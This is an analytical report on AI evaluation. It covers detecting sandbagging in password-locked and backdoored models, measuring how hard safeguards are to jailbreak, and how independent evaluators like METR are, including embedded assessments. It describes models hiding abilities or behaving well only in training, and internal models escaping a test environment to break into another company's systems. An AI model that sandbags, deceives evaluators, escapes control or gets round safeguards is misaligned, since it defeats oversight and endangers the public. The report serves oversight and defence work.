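
All of these results come from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform, and a model that came to sandbag in some other way might be easier or harder to catch.

Sandbagging might be easier to detect in a model that hasn't been taught when and how to fail, because the model would have to reason about it, perhaps in writing. Cedar's training in effect taught it both, so there was no plan to read. An easier trial game before the main one supports this. One of the sandbagging models in the trial had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform. It sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, and the blue team caught it.

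A model that is really sandbagging might resist training better than a password-locked model does. The lock is added by a little fine-tuning on top of an ability that took far longer to train, so it may be unusually easy to remove. When Roger and his co-authors built locks into small models from the start of training, they needed two to four times as many examples to remove them, which is a modest increase. Roger worries more that locked models have practised giving the right answers with the password, whereas a scheming model might be hiding something it could work out but had never written down. Such a model might also do well whenever it seemed to be in training and hold back again in the test.

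The laboratory results therefore probably understate how much an evaluator can learn from reading a current model's reasoning, and overstate how reliably training recovers a hidden ability.

Some laboratory models don't do what their makers intended. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Soopal and colleagues scored several detectors on eight models with hidden triggers, then discovered that the triggers didn't work with the prompt the detectors used, so the models hadn't been sandbagging during the test.

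### Signals that the developer controls

The blue team had the weights on its own computers, but an outside evaluator normally depends on the developer for everything in the table, including the reasoning text and the activations. A developer that wanted to hide an ability could edit the reasoning before showing it, return activations from a different model, or run the evaluator's training examples on a weaker checkpoint.

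This objection matters only if the developer is dishonest. If a model sandbags on its own and the developer wants to know about it, the developer has no reason to tamper with the signals, and deeper access helps both the developer and the evaluator.

The evaluator can make two basic checks against a dishonest developer. It can include a made-up fact in the training examples and see whether the model has learned it, which would show that some training took place. It can also instruct the model to underperform and see whether the probe scores rise, as the blue team did to check its probes. But a substitute model would pass both checks. To rule out substitution, the evaluator must either get proof that the signals come from the committed weights or run its own software on a machine whose copy of the weights it has checked.

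Even genuine signals can mislead, since the red team didn't tamper with anything the blue team saw.

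## Testing safeguards against determined attackers

Suppose an evaluator trains the sandbagging out of Larch's model and finds that it can complete 23 of the 40 practice break-ins. Larch can no longer defend the release by saying that the model is weak, so it has to argue that its safeguards will keep those abilities from people who would misuse them. The evaluator has to test that claim by attacking the safeguards.

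### What the safeguards take away

Evaluators can use a helpful-only variant to find out what a model can do, but they need the version customers will use to measure how much the safeguards reduce the help a misuser gets. OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biosafety testers models both with and without safeguards.

Results from testing a model with its safeguards off don't show how it performs with them on, or vice versa. UK AISI switched off both models' cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models solved Zero Energy, a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in, but the institute warns that the results don't reflect their performance in public use. It also turned off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), because they might have blocked the behaviour it wanted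 to observe.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so they can be compared directly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored much higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Fable 5's classifiers detected the hacking requests and passed them to Opus 4.8.

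That comparison shows how much the safeguards take away from someone who asks openly. A skilled attacker will try to get round them, so the evaluator also needs a score under attack. Suppose Larch's model completes 23 break-ins without safeguards, none with safeguards when the tester asks openly, and 20 when an expert attacks the safeguards. Suppose also that the attacker could manage two with older public models. The attack then recovers

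(20 − 2) / (23 − 2) ≈ 86%

of the ability that the new model adds. Counting how often the model complied would miss this, because a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, adds that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Layers of safeguards

Developers usually combine several safeguards. For GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, OpenAI describes four:

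- It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests.
- A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity and passes it to a slower monitor, which blocks high-risk answers.
- Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds get an automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them.
- Only verified users, such as companies defending their own networks, can get help with the most sensitive work.

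One layer of safeguards can make up for the failure of another. When outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, they got past the model's refusals through persistent attempts, but the monitor identified the high-priority cases. An evaluator who had tested the model without its monitor would have reported a weakness that customers couldn't easily exploit.

Layers can also depend on each other. The slower monitor checks only what the fast classifier flags. If the classifier flags 98% of dangerous content and the monitor blocks 95% of the dangerous content it receives, together they block about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). Even a perfect monitor would raise that only to 98%.

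Developers can't make every layer as strict as possible without also blocking defenders, who ask for many of the same things as attackers. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups, and that Fable 5 blocks both prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses with legitimate purposes, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Advisers to OpenAI argued that much authorised research on software flaws should remain available.

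An evaluator needs to know what the developer meant to block, since an answer the developer meant to allow isn't a failure. The evaluator should also measure how often the safeguards stop harmless work. Otherwise, a developer could pass the test with very strict filters and relax them once customers complained.

### Average refusal rates

The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Developers often report the reverse, the share of cases in which the model behaved properly. In OpenAI's tests of cyber requests, GPT-5.5 complied with the company's policy in 92.8% of difficult cases based on real use and 97.5% of artificial ones. These figures cover the model without the monitors.

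UK AISI then attacked the safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. It got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. An expert needed six hours to develop it.

The high averages and the jailbreak are compatible. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 attack methods, of which 49 never work and one always does. The attacks' average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds the working method will use it every time. OpenAI's own jailbreak benchmark partly accounts for this by reporting the defender's worst-case success rate instead of the average.

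An attacker's persistence also affects the success rate. The network company Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could keep trying. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% in conversations, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The rate fell for three Amazon models, so an evaluator can't work out one rate from the other.

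### Expert hours and the cost of an attack

A better measure of safeguards against skilled attackers is the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI counts a jailbreak as successful only if it reliably extracts information roughly as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

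FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures attackers' costs in dollars instead. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built software to recombine them automatically. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and calculated what an attacker using the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

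| System | Kind of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading model | Biological | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
| Unnamed leading model, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | UK AISI, reported by OpenAI |
| Grok 4.5 | Cyber | $24 | FAR.AI |
| Grok 4.5 | All domains tested | $58 | FAR.AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Domain not specified | Under $300 | FAR.AI |
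| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All domains tested | None found; estimated at over $14,000 | FAR.AI |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours may rest on a single search of each system, so it could be due to chance. If search times vary like the waiting times between random events, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more, as these do, about 5% of the time. The attack methods are better evidence of progress than the times, because the attack on the earlier system used a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new attack.

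Safeguards have also improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, UK AISI, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that reports only its biological result may therefore be describing the area where its safeguards are strongest. The same paper reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

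Evaluators cannot assume that a more capable model has stronger safeguards. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences.

The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard is also becoming a less stable measure of its strength. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs less skill but more computing power, so six expert hours may not represent the same level of protection from one year to the next.

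Dollar costs have a similar limitation. FAR.AI's figures assume an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's own software, but it found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The figures are most useful for comparing systems that faced the same attacks. They aren't market prices or the minimum a capable attacker would have to spend.

### No universal jailbreak in 40 expert hours

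Suppose Larch improves its safeguards, and an evaluator's experts spend 40 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. In a simple model, the experts are equally likely to succeed in any hour, and a search takes m hours on average. The chance that they find nothing in 40 hours is then

e^(−40/m)

This probability falls to 5% when m is about 13, so the result rules out, with 95% confidence, an average search time below about 13 hours for experts with the same skills, tools and information. It doesn't show that a search takes at least 40 hours.

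The table gives the chances for three longer averages. The last column is based on an assumed 1,000 hours of equally skilled work on the released model by people outside the company.

| Average search time | Chance of finding nothing in 40 hours | Chance that someone finds a jailbreak in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 14% | Over 99% |
| 100 hours | 67% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 96% | 63% |

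For a popular model, 1,000 hours isn't much. It takes only 6,000 people spending ten minutes each, though most would be much less skilled than the evaluator's experts. Once one person publishes a working method, others can use it without having to find it themselves.

Assuming a constant chance is crude. Experts usually try the most promising ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn how the safeguards respond. Five testers with different backgrounds might try a wider range of attacks in eight hours each than one tester would in 40. A useful report would list who the testers were, what they knew, which version they attacked, how many harmful requests they tried and what counted as success.

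The result still indicates that Larch's safeguards would probably stop a person who gives up after an hour, and that they are very unlikely to be as weak as the system that was broken in ten minutes. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

Fable 5 had a much longer test before release. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that participants in an external bug bounty (a programme that pays people to report flaws) spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same arithmetic, that rules out an average search time below about 330 hours. Within days of release, though, a jailbreak led to the model's suspension, which lasted 19 days according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic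 Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*.

The bounty's result may have been correct, because a jailbreak can be a serious concern without being universal. One that worked on 70% of cyber requests would fall short of FAR.AI's definition but could still help an attacker greatly. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a five-level severity scale based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, how easy it is to weaponize and how easy it is to discover. They are also working on a standard definition of "universal jailbreak", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

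### Fixes that nobody has retested

A developer that learns of a jailbreak before release will normally try to fix it, and the evaluator's finding then describes an outdated version of the system. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them, and the institute couldn't check the final version.

OpenAI said that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns (organised attacks by hired experts). The company describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, so its statement doesn't establish whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked. Blocking known attacks also doesn't show that new ones have become harder to find, since a filter can learn to recognise one method without getting better at stopping others.

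A retest should therefore repeat the old attack, try variations on it, and then search for new attacks. The new search needn't be very long. If experts still needed six hours on average to break GPT-5.5, the chance of finding nothing in 18 hours would be about 5%, so an 18-hour search that found nothing would have been fairly good evidence that the updates had made a universal jailbreak harder to find.

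A small change in settings can affect a model's resistance to attack as much as a new filter. In Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on the model's reasoning mode lowered the success rate by almost 45 percentage points. If an evaluator tested such a model with reasoning on and the developer released it with reasoning off, the report would greatly overstate the released model's safety.

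Retesting doesn't have to delay an urgent fix. A developer could release the fix immediately, state that nobody outside the company has tested it yet, and give the evaluator access to the new version within days.

### Accounts that the developer recognises

Before release, the developer knows which accounts belong to the evaluator, so it could apply stricter filters to them than to other users' accounts. It could also watch for a successful attack and block that method on the evaluator's accounts, and the evaluator would then report that the safeguards had worked.

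Fable 5's short-lived hidden safeguard shows that a developer can weaken a model's answers without telling the user. In a safeguard test, a weakened answer could make a successful attack look useless, though no developer is known to have done this to an evaluator.

Special treatment can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. Developers may exempt testers from account bans so they can keep working, while a real attacker might lose an account after a few suspicious requests and have to open another. If an expert needed 500 blocked attempts to develop a jailbreak, account monitoring might have stopped an ordinary user long before the 500th. The evaluator should report how many attempts the monitors flagged and whether those flags would have led to a ban.

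An evaluator can check for special treatment by repeating some of the attacks from ordinary accounts after release, using new prompts of the same kind. If the attacks work much better this time, the evaluator should ask the developer why, since the safeguards may have changed for other reasons.

### Telling evaluators how the safeguards work

Evaluators can use their time better if they know what each layer of a developer's safeguards does. Charnock and colleagues argue that details of the safeguards help outsiders find blind spots, probe likely weaknesses and check the developer's claims. Without such details, a tester with three days might spend most of that time learning things that a determined attacker could learn over several months.

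The same details would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Designers of encryption usually assume that attackers know how the system works, and keep only the key secret. AI developers have more reason to keep the design secret too, because a leaked key takes minutes to replace, while a weakness in a classifier may take weeks of retraining to remove. But secrecy gives limited protection when anyone can query the model. Hurel and colleagues count jailbreaks as a risk even at the lowest level of access.

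I think the best compromise is to test in two stages. In Larch's case, the experts could spend their first 20 hours with only the information that customers have, and the next 20 with a description of the safeguards. If they found nothing in the first stage and a universal jailbreak two hours into the second, readers would learn that the safeguards depended heavily on secrecy, which they couldn't tell from a single figure of 22 hours.

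Some information is much safer to share than the rest. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. Outsiders can use this list to judge whether an answer broke the rules without learning how the classifiers work. Developers could share more sensitive details only with a few named testers working on the company's own computers.

Evaluators face the same choice when they publish. FAR.AI makes its results and some edited examples public, but it held some attacks back from its tests. UK AISI reported how long its GPT-5.5 attack took and how widely it worked, which is enough for readers to judge the finding but not to repeat the attack.

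### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Unlike an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher using an ordinary account usually doesn't have the developer's permission to attack its safeguards. Developers' terms of service generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and monitoring systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal when both send the same prompts. The researcher could lose the account and might also fear a lawsuit.

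In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which Hurel and colleagues cite, Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A developer would promise not to take legal action against them (a legal safe harbour) and would protect their accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour).

Criminals could pose as researchers to claim this protection. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent reviewers decide who qualifies, which would also stop developers from choosing only friendly testers. Protection could also come with conditions, for example that testers first report serious flaws privately and don't use what they extract. But a company's promise wouldn't bind public prosecutors, so full protection would require a change in the law or in how prosecutors apply it.

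Developers have permitted some kinds of testing through bug bounties. OpenAI ran one for GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, and Anthropic opened another for cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned to the market. Bounties pay researchers and give them a clear way to report what they find. But the developer chooses the subject and the rules, so a researcher studying a different harm may have no protection. Longpre and colleagues similarly criticised companies' researcher access programmes as a poor substitute for independent access.

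UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far the software industry's rules for disclosing flaws could apply to AI safeguards. In software, a researcher typically reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it. This is harder with a jailbreak because a fix may block one version of the attack but not others. Publishing by a set deadline could then reveal a method that still works, while waiting for a complete fix could keep the finding secret indefinitely.

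## Whether evaluators are independent and free to report

An independent researcher who breaks a developer's safeguards may lose their account. An evaluator such as METR has more to lose, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. It has usually also signed a contract that limits what it can publish. If the need for access or the contract changes what the evaluator writes, its report can mislead readers even if the test was done correctly.

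### Five parts of independence

Many people would call an evaluator independent if the developer doesn't pay it. But a developer can influence a report in other ways, so it helps to ask about five things:

- money: would an unwelcome finding cost the evaluator income?
- personal ties: are its staff friends, relatives or former colleagues of the people whose work they examine, or do they hope to work for them?
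- choice of questions: who decides what the evaluator looks into?
- publication: who can change, delay or block the report?
- continued access: can the developer shut the evaluator out for an unwelcome finding?

Whether an evaluator is independent and whether it is free to report are separate questions. A charity that takes no money from developers may still have to let them approve what it publishes, while a consultant whom a developer pays well may have a contract that guarantees the right to publish.

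Evaluators have begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators can cite it when a developer offers worse terms, and readers can ask whether an evaluation met it. But evaluators wrote the standard themselves, and developers don't have to accept it.

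Financial auditors and bank examiners have worked under binding rules for much longer. A company listed on a US stock exchange pays its own auditor, an obvious weakness that the law tries to offset with other rules. Auditors can't own shares in a client, and members of an audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial job there. Auditing standards determine what the audit must cover. The company can dismiss its auditor, but it has to tell investors within days and disclose any recent disagreements.

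US bank examiners work for the government. Federal law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs, and the bank can't make them leave. But they keep most of their findings confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on them.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | US bank examiner | METR testing GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The client pays | Banks pay compulsory fees | No cash from developers | No cash, but free tokens |
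| Personal ties | Law restricts them | Law restricts them | METR manages and discloses them | METR manages and discloses them |
| Questions | Auditing standards | The regulator chooses | METR chose, within the access it got | METR chose, but Anthropic could decline requests |
| Publication | The auditor writes the opinion | Mostly confidential | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact |
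| Removal | The client can dismiss the auditor, but must disclose it | The bank has no say | OpenAI can stop giving access | Anthropic can stop giving access |

METR is more financially independent of the developers whose models it tests than an auditor is of its clients. But it has less protection against being dropped, because a developer that stops inviting an evaluator doesn't have to tell anyone.

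### The right to block a conclusion

METR began its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. The two had the same informal understanding about confidentiality as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR again says that it changed no conclusions because of the review, and adds that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information.

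METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warned them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". For instance, METR based its judgement of the model's abilities partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If those scores had not been public and had pointed to a dangerous jump in ability, OpenAI could have stopped METR from reporting that conclusion.

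METR's assurance that it changed nothing is good evidence that OpenAI didn't abuse its review, but weaker evidence that the review didn't affect what METR wrote, because an evaluator that expects an objection can soften a sentence before sending the draft. METR's openness about OpenAI's legal right counts in its favour, since a captured evaluator would have had a strong reason to leave it out.

METR also defends the arrangement, arguing that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence and that evaluators can develop their methods faster without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship.

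An invented example shows how much a right to block can matter even when the developer rarely uses it. Suppose that 10% of new models have a certain serious danger, and that an evaluator finds it in 70% of those models and never reports it by mistake. If the evaluator can publish freely, a model with a clean report has about a 3% chance of being dangerous:

0.03 / (0.90 + 0.03) ≈ 3.2%

If developers remove half of these findings but allow the rest of the report to be published, a clean report leaves a chance of about 7% (0.065 / 0.965). If they remove all of the findings, the chance is 10%, the same as before testing.

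The evaluator can repair much of this damage if it has the right to say that the developer removed something important. Readers would then know which reports had nothing important removed. They still couldn't conclude that the material removed from the others revealed a danger, since developers also remove trade secrets.

Contracts have started to give evaluators the right to say whether a company made redactions. For the risk exercise that METR ran in February and March 2026, each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. By November, METR could say in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Apollo Research calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's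 agreement to them as an essential part of their work together.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator has employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually works in the developer's offices. Supporters offer this as the main answer to the limits of testing through an API, where an evaluator can study only the model that answers. An evaluator embedded at Larch could have seen in the training schedule that ten more days of training were coming, and asked for a retest. It could also have compared its scores with Larch's own and asked the engineers why the two differed.

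*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest treatment so far of placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. They stress that many risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, often before release, and that a tester with only API access can't examine this. They also expect embedding to improve security, because evaluators can look at sensitive systems on the premises instead of receiving copies. Evaluators' own systems can be attacked. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

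The early pilots were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. The evaluators found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring systems that the developers hadn't known about.

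Although the evaluators were on site during the six-day investigation, they couldn't send questions to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. According to Charnock and colleagues, there was also so much material that the evaluators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Developers have reason to hesitate about larger visits, because evaluators in the office may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work or find misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the visitors, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off-site, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

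### Seven choices in designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues organise the design of these arrangements around seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, when they come, how long they stay, what terms govern the work, what the public learns, and who hears about a serious problem.

Under one proposal, evaluators would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended throughout their development. Evaluators would have access to the same systems, documents and conversations as employees who assess similar risks. The developer could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason.

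They prefer that evaluators stay continuously rather than visit for a fixed period. A developer can postpone a sensitive project for six weeks much more easily than for a year, and an evaluator who stays can check whether earlier repairs worked. Where a continuous presence isn't feasible yet, they suggest periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which would make it harder for a developer to tidy up beforehand.

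Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could see each report first and redact a narrow class of sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions.

Publication may be too slow for an urgent danger, so evaluators would also be able to escalate their concerns. They would first go to a senior employee formally responsible for the response, and then to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. All of these are part of the developer's own governance. Charnock and colleagues would later add a government body for serious concerns that the developer had failed to address.

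Both large pledges to host embedded evaluators came in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was committing unilaterally, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Both companies have kept their promises, but in different ways.

| | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November pilots |
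|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as employees doing similar work | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | METR publishes, with no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow, with a note if they matter | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |

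### Anthropic's terms for six METR employees

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR can publish its findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it set in advance, and it decides which passages fall under them.

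A fixed list of categories gives METR much more protection than a general right of approval. If a finding embarrasses Anthropic but reveals no secrets, METR can publish it. But the protection depends on how broad the categories are and on the judgment of the company METR is examining. A neutral reader could settle disputes, as judges sometimes do when they read contested documents in private to decide whether a claim of secrecy is justified.

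Anthropic says its evaluators need both expertise and independence. It defines independence partly as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. These requirements can conflict because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked at a developer or with its staff, while a complete outsider might need months to learn what to ask. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it doesn't rely solely on METR.

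### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings. OpenAI's protocols cover secure workspaces, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

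Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on-site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

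A narrow scope helps because six weeks is enough to review one set of tests properly, but not to understand a company of OpenAI's size. The risk is that if a developer invites evaluators to examine only the things it does well, the public can get too rosy a picture even when every report is accurate.

OpenAI had signalled in September that it wanted some say over this. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for its assessors to work to. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a published safety claim is wrong, because readers may rely on the claim in the meantime.

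NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that the November terms don't amount to employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than Altman's, so OpenAI can plausibly have met it without keeping his promise.

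### The redacted evidence of November 2026

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic is the best available test of these arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

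METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but not most of the reasons for them. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, what METR saw but couldn't describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment more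 than is ideal.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is believable, because competitors would want to read estimates of algorithmic progress and accounts of bottlenecks. But a developer that wanted to hide how close it was to fully automated research would redact the same material, so the redactions alone don't establish the motive. Keeping the material from competitors also has some safety value, because publishing it could help other companies move faster and increase the danger that METR was trying to measure.

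METR's other findings are better evidence about how Anthropic used its power. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

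METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic presumably didn't welcome either finding, but both were published. As far as an outsider can judge, the redactions removed evidence but no unwelcome conclusions.

Readers also have more reason to believe some conclusions than others. METR's published analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is about as wide as the one METR said wouldn't surprise it, so a reader who distrusts METR can get fairly close to its headline figure without the hidden evidence. The claim that AI caused 80% of the speed-up is harder to check because outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose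 between the possible causes.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion that Anthropic could suppress, but Anthropic presumably knew its own figures and could have guessed what METR would find.

One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR sensibly disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but readers learned of the conflict only because METR chose to tell them.

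### Gyges's argument that METR is not a meaningful check

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges respects METR's professionalism but argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges published the essay in September, before METR's six employees moved in and the redacted report appeared, so later events are relevant to each premise.

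#### Close ties

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Accountants normally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing.

The argument also rests on METR's financial ties to AI developers. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which developers sell and which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding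 includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

Gyges suspects that the $10 million was meant for METR all along, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. Losing it would hurt METR but wouldn't force it to close, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the $10 million is part of that total, it makes up about 14% of it.

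Anthropic's free tokens probably create a smaller conflict of interest for METR than their price suggests. METR mostly used them to analyse data for the assessment, so the tokens covered a cost of examining Anthropic rather than adding to anyone's salary. Free tokens for unrelated research would be a more serious conflict, because METR could lose them by offending the donor.

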